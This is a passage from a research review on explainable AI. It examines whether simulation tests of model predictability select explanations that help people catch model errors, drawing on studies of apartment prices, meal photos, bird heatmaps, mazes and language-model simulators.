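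People could also anchor on the model's price, which everyone with a model saw. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, found that numbers supplied by an experimenter influence people more under cognitive load. A busy display might strengthen the influence of the model's price in the same way, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that by overload they mean visual clutter, not a strain on working memory. The evidence differs for numbers that people come up with themselves, as participants did when they guessed the model's price. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a study of such anchors in which load made no difference.

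Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, questions whether people who follow a model should be described as biased. Here, ten practice apartments had given participants good reason to rely on the model's prices. Their mistake was continuing to rely on them when an apartment's layout gave them reason to stop.

### Predictability did not cause the harm

These results probably don't show that predictable models hide their mistakes, because showing people a model's coefficients did not always make it easier to predict. It cut their error in predicting the two-feature model from $206,000 to $132,000, but raised their error for the eight-feature model from $239,000 to $261,000.

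These experiments link worse corrections to seeing the model's workings while judging a case. If being able to predict the model stopped people from correcting it, those who saw eight coefficients should have corrected it best, because they were the worst at predicting it. But the harm on the three-bathroom apartment was found for both groups that saw the model's workings, taken together, and it did not depend significantly on the number of features in either of the first two experiments. In the first experiment the dependence was fairly close to significant, so the harm may have differed somewhat between the two models.

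The researchers themselves used the coefficients to find the model's mistakes. They saw from the formula that the model would greatly overvalue extra bathrooms if nothing else about the apartment changed, and they designed the odd apartments to trigger that mistake. They point out that this would have been difficult with a black box. The participants who saw the two-feature model had the same formula, and most of them presumably knew that few buyers want three bathrooms and one bedroom, so they had both things the loan officer needed.

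But the researchers were looking for a failure and could invent any apartment to produce one. The participants had to estimate the price of an apartment somebody else had chosen, and nothing in their instructions suggested looking for faults in the formula. A clinical safety officer is in the researchers' position, and a radiologist is in the participants'. Someone in the safety officer's position could study the formula at leisure, conclude that the model fails on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and pass that on to whoever handles the cases. The message in the fourth experiment did something similar.

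### Warning people about unusual cases

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest building such warnings into real systems by training a second model to recognise unusual inputs. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first and hiding the coefficients until someone asks to see them. They present all of these as ideas for future tests.

The warning in their experiment was always accurate because the researchers already knew which apartments were odd. An automatic detector would miss some odd cases and flag some harmless ones, and people who see many false alarms may stop reading the warnings. Even with a perfect warning, people still valued the 726-square-foot apartment at $1.27 million on average, more than any of the four real one-bedroom apartments of similar size had sold for.

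A warning about unusual inputs also doesn't help people catch mistakes on ordinary ones. One of the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment had three bedrooms and two bathrooms in 1,530 square feet, a layout that would not have set off a warning. It sold for $2.53 million, which was $560,000 more than the two-feature formula gives. That error is larger in dollars than the one on the two-bathroom apartment, but much smaller as a share of the price (22% against 83%).

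Asking people for their own estimates first doesn't require a detector, and the results of the third experiment are encouraging. But it wasn't a clean test of the idea, because the experiment made other changes too. It no longer asked people to guess what price the model would predict, and it cut the practice apartments from ten to three and showed those without a model, so people had much less time to get used to the model's prices.

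### Other models, tasks and people

All four experiments used members of the public, a single neighbourhood and a linear model. Participants received a flat fee, with no bonus for accuracy. The evidence on mistakes comes from three apartments, two of them invented, and the model overpriced all three. The researchers expect the results might differ with experts or other kinds of model.

Later studies have changed some of these conditions, without repeating the apartment design. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 participants to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather, the time of day and the type of day, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Participants could use an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, as the apartment formula does, but lets each contribution follow a curve. Half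 of them saw plots of those curves. They were slightly more willing to use the model and slightly more accurate than the other half, but neither difference was significant.

That matches the apartment results for ordinary cases. It is less informative about mistakes, because the researchers planted no glaring errors. But of the 68 people who beat the model, 67 could see its predictions, and the researchers take this as a sign that people can spot and correct some of a model's shortcomings.

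*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) gave people a deliberately weakened model. Participants saw plots of how the model worked and answered questions about where it went wrong. They chose the right answer out of six about a third of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Their own predictions had an average error of 99, compared with 121 for the model. So seeing how a model works doesn't prevent people from finding its weak spots, at least when someone asks them to look. Everyone saw the plots, so the results can't show whether the plots helped.

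The most favourable result for transparency comes from a study of experts. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professionals who mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. The professionals used a neural network either as a black box or with displays of its confidence and the signals that most influenced its output. They sometimes had the network's help from the start and sometimes used it to review a recording they had already scored themselves.

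Transparency helped most in the review, where the median score for identifying individual arousals was about 30% higher with the transparent version than with the black box, though the work took longer. Like the participants in the third apartment experiment, these experts had formed their own judgement before they saw the model's reasons. But the sample was only eight people. The scores also cover events the network got right as well as those it got wrong, so an expert could raise her score by accepting more of its correct answers without catching more of its mistakes.

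## Do tests of predictability pick the explanations that help people catch errors?

In the apartment experiments, people saw either a model's workings or only its answers. Developers more often have to choose among several kinds of explanation. A simulation test is a cheap way to choose because it needs no experts, and no people at all if a language model makes the predictions. But the explanation that scores best is only useful to someone like the radiologist if it also helps her catch errors.

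Few researchers have tested the same explanations for both purposes. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers and listed only five under both headings. One is the apartment study, one is about plates of food, one is about a model that analyses video, and two are about decisions such as predicting who will reoffend. A table in their appendix lists a sixth, on image recognition.

### Plates of food

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of test. They used 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered this question correctly for 75% of the plates.

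The AI came with two kinds of explanation, one showing four photographs of meals it treated as similar and the other listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Either could reveal a mistake. In one case, the photographs showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In another, the ingredient list named avocados and bacon when the meal contained apples and beets.

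In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the second, people saw the AI's answer and gave their own, and 65 of them also saw explanations. Everyone who saw explanations had example photographs for half of the meals and ingredient lists for the other half.

| | Example photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI, all plates | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was faulty | 40% | 41% |
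| Own answer right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own answer right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The explanations tied on the simulation test. But when people made their own decisions, they caught 15 percentage points more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs, a statistically significant difference. They also rejected slightly more right answers (22% against 19%), but sensitivity calculated from the group averages was still higher with the photographs (d′ of about 1.10 against 0.83).

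Asking people what they liked would have been a worse way to pick explanations that help catch errors than running the simulation test. In the second experiment, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more, although participants caught fewer of its mistakes. In the first experiment, 62% preferred the photographs.

Buçinca and colleagues think the tests gave different results because they demand different amounts of attention. People have to study an explanation to predict what the AI will do, but they can glance at it or ignore it when judging a meal themselves. People in the first experiment also found the ingredient lists more demanding to think through. The researchers then had 11 people think aloud while making their own decisions. Eight preferred the photographs, as people in the prediction experiment had, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations.

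The simulation scores were also low, at 64% on average. The researchers told participants the true fat content of each meal, so they could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting that the AI would be right. To score lower than that, they must often have predicted a mistake where the AI made none.

Here the simulation test missed a difference, which is less serious than ranking the worse kind of explanation higher. The difference comes from few cases, because each person saw only three of the AI's mistakes with each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Even with the explanations, people averaged 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting all of the AI's answers.

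### Letting people experiment with the model

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested interactive explanations, which seem well suited to learning how a model behaves. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, or guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Some saw the model's prediction with the important features highlighted. Others could also change the input, for example by making a defendant younger, and see whether the prediction changed. The study used three datasets, with 1,296 participants for each.

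Participants found the interactive version more useful for the two datasets on defendants, but it didn't make their decisions more accurate. They don't seem to have learned much about the model from it either. In an exploratory analysis of the same two datasets, people who had used it named age, race and other demographic features as important more often, and the features that counted most in the model's calculations less often. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

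So the two measures agree here, since neither favours the interactive version. But naming important features is a weak substitute for predicting outputs. Someone can know that prior arrests influence a model's predictions most and still not know what it will predict for a particular defendant.

### Heatmaps of birds

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) provides a stronger test, with 19 studies of image explanations and 50 people in each. Many of the images showed birds, which most participants could not identify themselves. The researchers also hid the species names so people would have to rely on the explanations.

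Two of the methods they tested produce heatmaps. Grad-CAM is added to an existing image classifier and highlights the regions that counted towards a given label. BagNet is itself a classifier. It looks at small patches of the image separately, adds up the evidence for each label, and always chooses the label with the highest total. Its heatmaps show that evidence.

In one task, participants saw a single explanation and judged whether the model's answer was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species. They said which species they thought was correct and which one they thought the model had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on either question.

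| Bird images | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: picked the model's choice | 69.2% | 50.4% |
| Model right: picked the correct species | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Model wrong: picked the model's choice | 53.6% | 30.0% |
| Model wrong: picked the correct species | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Single explanation: wrong answers caught | 32.8% | 42.4% |
| Single explanation: right answers rejected | 27.6% | 24.4% |

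Grad-CAM helped people predict the model's choices much better than BagNet did. When the model was wrong, Grad-CAM users identified its choice more than half the time, while BagNet users did little better than guessing. But Grad-CAM users were no better than chance at finding the correct species in those cases. They also caught fewer wrong answers when they saw a single explanation, with a sensitivity of about 0.15, compared with 0.50 for BagNet users.

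These figures suggest how one explanation can be good for prediction and bad for catching errors. If the heatmap for the model's chosen species looks the most convincing even when the choice is wrong, people can use it to tell what the model chose, but it will also persuade them that the choice was right.

But the evidence for such a conflict is weak. Judging by the spread of scores in the paper, Grad-CAM's 24-point lead in predicting wrong answers is very unlikely to be due to chance, but BagNet's leads of 6 and 10 points on the other two measures could be. The conflict also disappeared when Kim and colleagues used photographs of ordinary objects. Users of the two methods then predicted the model's wrong answers about equally well (35.6% with Grad-CAM and 34.0% with BagNet), and Grad-CAM users caught more of them (44.8% against 35.6%). The two methods also explain different classifiers,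 so some of the difference between them may come from the kinds of mistake each classifier makes.

BagNet's poor prediction scores are surprising because participants only had to find the heatmap with the most evidence to know the model's answer. On birds the model got right, they managed this half the time. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for the leading candidates look alike to people. An explanation can therefore describe a model's rule exactly and still be hard for people to use.

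The two remaining methods compared parts of the image with parts of training images. One of them, ProtoPNet, had the highest catch rate on birds, at 46.4%. Kim and colleagues didn't ask the participants who saw these methods to predict the model's output, so a developer who chose by simulation score would not have considered ProtoPNet.

### When being misled counts as a correct prediction

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) adapted these tasks for a pilot study. They had built a new bird classifier, IsoPartFormer, which divides a bird into parts, examines each part and each pair of parts in isolation, and adds up the evidence. Its explanation lists how much each part and pair contributed. When the researchers removed a part from an image, the effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the part's stated contribution, compared with 0.34 for the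 best rival method.

Each of 33 people saw explanations from IsoPartFormer and three other methods, including Grad-CAM. The last column of the table averages how often people accepted right answers and how often they rejected wrong ones. Someone guessing would score 50%.

| | Picked the true species | "Simulatability" | Judged whether the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
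| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |

IsoPartFormer ranks first on simulatability but third at helping people judge the model's answers, and Grad-CAM's ranks are the reverse. If the column names accurately described what was measured, this would be a clear example of a simulation test picking the wrong explanation.

But Tomczyk and colleagues asked people to pick the true species out of four, not to predict the model's choice. They counted an answer as a successful simulation whenever it matched the model's choice, so someone who was trying to name the right bird and made the same mistake as the model was counted as having predicted it.

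Each method had 99 trials and, going by the published percentages, IsoPartFormer was right on 49 of them. Someone who always named the true species would have matched the model on only those 49, for a simulatability of 49.5%. The participants named the true species less than half the time, but their simulatability was 51.5%.

On the 50 trials where IsoPartFormer was wrong, people chose its mistaken species 23 times and the true species 15 times. On the 50 wrong trials with Grad-CAM, they chose the model's mistake 14 times and the true species 16 times. IsoPartFormer leads Grad-CAM by 13 trials on simulatability, and 9 of those come from people making the model's mistake while trying to get the right answer, which a test of error detection would count as failing to catch the error.

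The last column directly measures error detection, and its results still count against the idea that a more faithful explanation will expose mistakes. People rejected 57.1% of the wrong answers with Grad-CAM and 40.8% with IsoPartFormer. Each person did three trials with each method, so the uncertainty is large and the two methods' ranges overlap. Tomczyk and colleagues are running a bigger study.

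Grad-CAM's results also differ between the two bird experiments. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, it was the better of the two heatmaps for prediction but barely helped people judge whether the model was right (52.6% on the same kind of average). In the newer study, it was the best of four for judging. The researchers measured prediction differently, and the classifiers may have differed too. A ranking of explanations from one experiment may not hold for another model.

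### Why right answers tell us so little

When a model is right, predicting its output and solving the task require the same answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, on birds the model got right, Grad-CAM users scored 69.2% when asked for the model's choice and 71.2% when asked for the correct species. On birds it got wrong, the scores were 53.6% and 26.4%.

An overall simulation score combines these two kinds of case:

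simulation accuracy = p × (matches on right outputs) + (1 − p) × (matches on wrong outputs),

where p is the model's accuracy and each kind of match is a proportion. If a model is right 95% of the time, a person who knows every true answer will predict it 95% of the time without knowing anything about it. Everything an explanation could teach her about its mistakes has to fit into the last five points.

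The score is more informative when the test set contains more mistakes, which is why Person B did so much worse at predicting the hospital tool on a balanced set. If all the outputs were wrong, she would score only 10%, while Person A, who knew the tool's rule, would still score 100%.

However, a test that included only the model's mistakes would be easy to cheat. If each question had two possible answers, anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the wrong answer every time, so the test also has to include some questions the model gets right.

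Even a good score on the model's mistakes is ambiguous, because people can predict a mistake without recognizing it as one. The loan officer who knows that a model ignores bankruptcies can predict that it will wrongly approve a bankrupt applicant. A novice who thinks that only income matters will make the same prediction but expect the approval to be right. In the bird experiment with Grad-CAM, people picked the model's wrong choice in 53.6% of cases and the correct species in 26.4%. So in at least 27% of cases they predicted the model's mistake without knowing the right answer.

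### Language models that take the test

The problem is worse in automated tests, because a language model has often already learned a lot about the task. To study this, Poché and colleagues rebuilt ConSim, an automated simulation test from 2025. In ConSim, a language model receives information about a classifier, such as examples of its outputs or an account of the concepts it uses. The language model then predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts, which come without explanations. The classifier is wrong on half of these texts.

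With only a task description and the class names to go on, the language models still scored above 70% on several datasets. That takes agreement with at least 40% of the mistakes, because at most 50 matches in 100 texts can come from right outputs, and the other 20 must come from the 50 wrong ones:

(70 − 50) ÷ 50 = 40%.

If the language model failed to predict some of the classifier's correct outputs, it must have matched even more of the classifier's mistakes. It had no information about this particular classifier, so it must have made many of the same errors itself. A classifier tends to go wrong on texts that are ambiguous or have a doubtful "correct" label, and another model will often get the same ones wrong.

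On film reviews, the language models behaved like Person B. Their predictions matched the true label almost every time, whatever the prompt contained, so on a balanced set they were bound to score about 50% at predicting the classifier.

When the prompt included explanations, three of the four language models improved slightly and the fourth did worse. One comparison casts doubt on whether the scores measure the quality of an explanation. A classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method described its concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", and marked these as counting against the dentist label. Both methods scored 71.2%, averaged over the three kinds of prompt that included concepts.

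Poché and colleagues also tried instructing the language model to reproduce the classifier's output even where it would disagree, but this generally lowered the scores.

They interpret these results as a sign that the language model takes a shortcut, mostly solving the task itself and using the explanation to make small adjustments. The explanations helped most on a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the task is hard to solve directly. Their language models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and worked without step-by-step reasoning. A much stronger model might make better use of an explanation, though it would also be better at solving the task directly.

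To guard against the shortcut, some versions of the ConSim test replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0". A language model that can recognise a surgeon's biography must then infer from the examples and explanations which label stands for surgeons.

To test this defence, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that is useless by design. It gives the name of the predicted class as the only concept behind the prediction. When the class names are visible, the explanation for predicting "surgeon" is just the concept "surgeon". When they are hidden, it reveals that Class_0 means surgeon, so the language model can go back to solving the task for itself. This explanation beat all the real ones in the hidden-name version of the test. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because a word like "scalpel" gives the same information.

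A developer who used the hidden-name test could therefore pick the explanation that best describes the classes. It might help someone who doesn't know what a category means, but it contains nothing about where the classifier goes wrong, which the safety officer and the radiologist both need to know.

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's errors in the test and always comparing real explanations with one that only leaks the labels. They also advise using several language models as predictors and choosing tasks that those models can't easily solve from what they already know.

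### Testing for both goals

These recommendations would improve simulation tests, but the tests still wouldn't measure whether people catch errors. Measuring that requires a second test with the same model, explanations and cases.

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, come close to this design. They compared four common types of explanation on two tasks, predicting reoffending and predicting which trees cover a piece of land. They tested whether each type helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. The tests of understanding included guessing the model's predictions and saying how changing one feature would affect them.

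A full test could divide people into two groups, one to predict the model's answers and one to check them. The prediction group would study the model's behaviour with or without explanations, then see new cases without explanations, which might give away the model's answer. For each new case, they would say what they think the model will answer and what they think is true. Recording both would distinguish people who foresee a mistake from people who would make the same mistake. The checking group would see the model's answer, with or without its explanation, and accept or reject it. No one should be in both groups, because in the apartment experiments a participant's guess at the model's answer may have influenced her own estimate.

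Both groups would need to see many of the model's mistakes, including some on unfamiliar kinds of input, because an explanation that helps people catch one kind of mistake may not help with another. Liu and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending using only defendants in their mid-twenties or older, then tested people on younger defendants as well. The models did worse on the younger defendants, and people were less willing to accept wrong predictions about them. With biographies, people were no more sceptical of wrong answers on the unfamiliar inputs, which were unusually short texts.

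The researchers would then have to adjust their results for the high share of mistakes in the test set. Suppose that each case has two possible answers, and that people given a certain explanation catch 60% of the model's wrong answers and reject 20% of its right ones. On a test set where the model is wrong half the time, they would give the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they accepted everything. But suppose the model is right 90% of the time in practice. Out of 1,000 cases, they would correct 60 of its 100 mistakes but overturn 180 right answers, leaving 780 correct, compared with 900 if they accepted everything.

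Whether that makes the explanation harmful depends on the decision. Guo and colleagues argue that before researchers evaluate an explanation, they should define the decision by stating what the person is uncertain about, what information she sees, what she can do, and how good or bad each outcome is. If a missed bleed on a scan is ten times as bad as a false alarm, accepting everything does 1,000 units of harm (100 missed mistakes at 10 each). Using the explanation does 580, from 40 missed mistakes and 180 false alarms. In a job where every mistake is equally bad, the same test results would count against the explanation, because using it leads to more mistakes in total.

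## When does an explanation let a person check the answer?

Fok and Weld think an explanation improves someone's decision to accept or reject a model's answer only as far as it lets her verify that answer. Most of the explanations covered so far describe how the model arrived at its answer, which they think is the wrong thing to show her. In their view, it hardly matters whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning faithfully. They limit the claim to decisions about single cases. People who debug a model, or who want to know whether it will work on new kinds of input, may well need a faithful explanation.

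### A path through a maze

In their main example, an AI says whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can check the answer only by solving the maze. If the AI says yes and draws a path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes much less time than searching for a path.

Nobody has a fast general method of solving *NP-complete* problems, but anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. Fok and Weld give the example of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Fifty points have 3⁵⁰ possible colourings, or about 7 × 10²³, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once. The colouring is a *certificate*, meaning evidence that makes an answer quick to check. A path drawn through a maze also makes the answer quick to check, but the comparison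 is loose because ordinary mazes are slow only for people to solve, not for computers.

An unbroken path through the maze proves that there is a way out, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Another path may exist, and the person has to solve the maze herself to find out. To prove that there is no way out, the AI would have to show her something else, such as an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit.

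Even a weak AI can be useful if people can recognise its right answers. Fok and Weld imagine a task of sorting images into 1,000 categories, with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time accepts the AI's answer when it checks out and otherwise relies on herself. If the AI's mistakes are no harder for her than other images, she will be right

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

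of the time, which is better than either could do alone.

A small change to the question can make the same explanation nearly useless. If the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest, a path to its chosen exit proves little, because another exit may be nearer. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would do better if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit. People could then compare the paths easily, but they would still have to trust that each path was the shortest one to its exit.

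An explanation can let a person check an answer without describing how the AI found it. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct the argument afterwards. A listener can still check that argument, even though it misdescribes how they reached the answer. The full list of weights in a large linear model describes exactly how the model computes its answers, but nobody could use it to check one.

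Fok and Weld also draw on psychology experiments with groups. To solve a mathematical puzzle, a group needs only one member with the right answer, as long as that member can demonstrate it and the others know enough to recognise a correct solution. So verification also depends on knowledge of the subject, which the loan officer had and the novice lacked.

### Twenty-nine results

To support the thesis, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results, each for one study and one task.

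| Does the explanation allow verification? | Complementary performance? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Unclear | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

In the three unclear cases, people who saw explanations did better than people alone or the AI alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence.

The pattern has no exceptions, and luck is not a plausible explanation. With the unclear cases excluded, five labels assigned at random to the remaining 26 results would match the five successes about once in 66,000 tries. A more serious worry is that Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification when they already knew the experiments' results, and they give no procedure for deciding.

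Some of Fok and Weld's labels would be hard to guess without knowing how the studies turned out. Two of the studies gave people written rationales for answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld classify the one that succeeded as allowing verification and the other as not. Participants in the successful study could interact with the model, which may well have made checking easier, but that needs separate evidence.

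One of the successes, a study of the trivia game Quiz Bowl, is also doubtful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had listed the same study among those without complementary performance, because the AI reportedly outplayed top trivia players. Fok and Weld both co-wrote that earlier paper. If the earlier reading is right, verification didn't produce complementary performance here. The thesis that verification is necessary but not sufficient could still hold, but the pattern would have an exception.

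The format of the explanation could also account for the results, since 19 of the 21 failures used feature importance or heatmaps and four of the five successes used written rationales. To separate verifiability from format, researchers would have to hold the format fixed and vary how hard the answer is to check, or ask judges who don't know the results to do the labelling.

### Explanations against a confidence score

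Two of the three unclear results come from Bansal and colleagues' experiments. They had noticed that explanations seemed to help mostly in studies where the AI was far more accurate than the people, who could improve just by accepting more of its answers. So they chose cases where people and the AI were about equally accurate.

The study's 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. In pilot studies, people working without the AI scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the law questions.

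Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw explanations, for the AI's answer alone or for its two leading answers. An adaptive version added the second explanation only when the AI was unsure. For reviews, the explanations were highlighted words, chosen by a standard feature-importance method or by one of the researchers. For the law questions, they were arguments of at most two sentences. The researchers took arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and wrote equally polished ones for wrong answers. Participants who labelled reviews earned a larger bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so copying the AI wouldn't earn it.

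On the beer reviews, people in the main experiment scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. On all three tasks, people with the AI scored higher than either the AI or people alone. People did not score significantly higher with any type of explanation than with the confidence score alone, even when a person had picked the highlights.

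The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. People seem to have become more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. On book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious, so people learned to distrust the AI.

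The confidence score was hard to beat. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was wrong on only one of the 25 where it was most confident and on seven of the other 25. A person who noticed this could focus on the second group. The researchers had calibrated the scores on reviews with known true labels, so the scores contained information about the truth that the highlights did not.

Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. In a sample of written comments, 17 people (about 5%) described using them to validate the AI's reasoning, while 29 used the highlights to read faster.

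Fok and Weld's thesis fits these results fairly well. A highlighted compliment doesn't show whether a whole review is positive. The law questions have demonstrable answers, but a short argument for one option doesn't show that the other three are worse. The confidence scores are harder to reconcile with any broader version of the thesis, because people who saw them achieved complementary performance even though the scores don't let anyone verify an answer.

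### What a check costs

If verification matters because it saves effort, people should use explanations more when the saving is larger. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with 731 people in five studies. They treat overreliance as a choice. A person can accept the AI's answer for free, or she can make the effort to solve the problem or check the explanation. Put simply, she should check when the effort costs her less than

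reward × (chance of being right after checking − chance of being right by accepting).

If an AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, a perfect check is worth 50 × 0.20 = 10 cents. If a correct answer earns one cent, the check is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people will bother. People also have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If it is right 99% of the time, a perfect check on a 50-cent question is worth half a cent.

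People had to say which of four exits they could reach from the start of a maze. The mazes were 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares, and the AI was right on 80% of them in most of the studies. Some people saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its path, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

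The table shows how much more people overrelied in the first condition than in the second. The numbers are in the units of the researchers' statistical model, so their signs and relative sizes matter more than their absolute values.

| Comparison | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze: answer only, highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium maze: answer only, highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
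| Large maze: answer only, highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium maze: written path, highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Large maze: written path, highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Large maze: 1 cent, 50 cents per correct answer | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, where solving the maze alone took the most work. In an exploratory analysis, it also made people more accurate in those mazes. The evidence that explanations don't help in easier mazes is weaker, because the intervals for those mazes are wide enough to include a sizeable benefit.

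The comparison between the written and highlighted paths is the most convincing part. Both contain the same information and are equally faithful or unfaithful to the AI, so they differ only in how hard they are to check. The written directions did no better than showing the answer alone. In a smaller exploratory study, the researchers made mistakes even easier to see by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

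The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer, or 50 for doing it with an explanation as well. If they chose the explanation, the next offer for that option fell to 25 credits, and if they refused, it rose to 75. After five choices, the offer was close to the amount at which they had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

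These experiments also come close to separating error detection from prediction. The researchers simulated the AI by choosing its answers and drawing its paths, so the explanations couldn't be faithful to any reasoning. They spread the mistakes over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that nobody would notice a pattern. A participant could catch a mistake by looking at the path without being able to predict which maze the AI would get wrong next.

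The explanations were unrealistically good, though. A real system might name the right exit but draw a faulty path to it, and people who had learned to reject every broken path would reject a right answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that their account also explains Bansal's results, because the reviews were easy to judge without help and the arguments about the law questions took too much effort to check. That is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, and nobody had measured how much effort either task took.

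### Making people think first

Another remedy leaves the explanation as it is and makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses interrupt snap diagnoses.

In one study, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and left it off its list of what was on the plate.

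Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, people had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

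The 8% is startling because people with no AI found the right ingredient about half the time, and anyone who compared the AI's list with the photograph could have seen that something was missing. An explanation that allows a check helps only people who make the check. Forcing recovered less than half of what people had lost by seeing the AI's wrong answers.

Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right about a meal, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw the explanation immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. On these rough figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

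People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so they may choose not to use those designs.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing would mainly help people who enjoy hard thinking (a trait called *need for cognition*). When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait and from 3% to 6% among the rest. Only the first increase was statistically significant. But the share of answers with the correct ingredient to remove rose by 21 points in the first group and 17 in the second, so the gap between the groups may be smaller than the first comparison suggests.

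In Vasconcelos's account, a clearer explanation reduces the effort of checking an answer, while forcing increases the effort of accepting one. The two could be combined. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a simulation test works like strong forcing, so an explanation is likely to look better in one than in ordinary use.

### Arguments from language models

These experiments used simulated AIs or small models, and language models can now write a fluent argument for almost any answer. Newer work mostly confirms that such arguments can persuade people without helping them check. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how language models ask clarifying questions, says in its description of the field that explanations can make people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. It also cites evidence that showing sources helps people reject wrong ones. *AI explanations may do more harm than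 good*, an article in the trade publication iStart, reports on a study in which narrative explanations made people less likely to overrule flawed recommendations, because they relied on the text instead of checking for themselves.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a more mixed result. People judged whether AI-generated answers about documents were true. Some had only the document, while others also had retrieved passages or an explanation by a language model. Both aids sped up checking without lowering overall accuracy, but explanations also led people to rely on the AI more. When an answer was a list or a summary that drew on several parts of the document, accuracy was somewhat lower with either aid than with the document alone. Vasconcelos's account predicts something similar, because such answers take more work to check, while accepting them still takes none.

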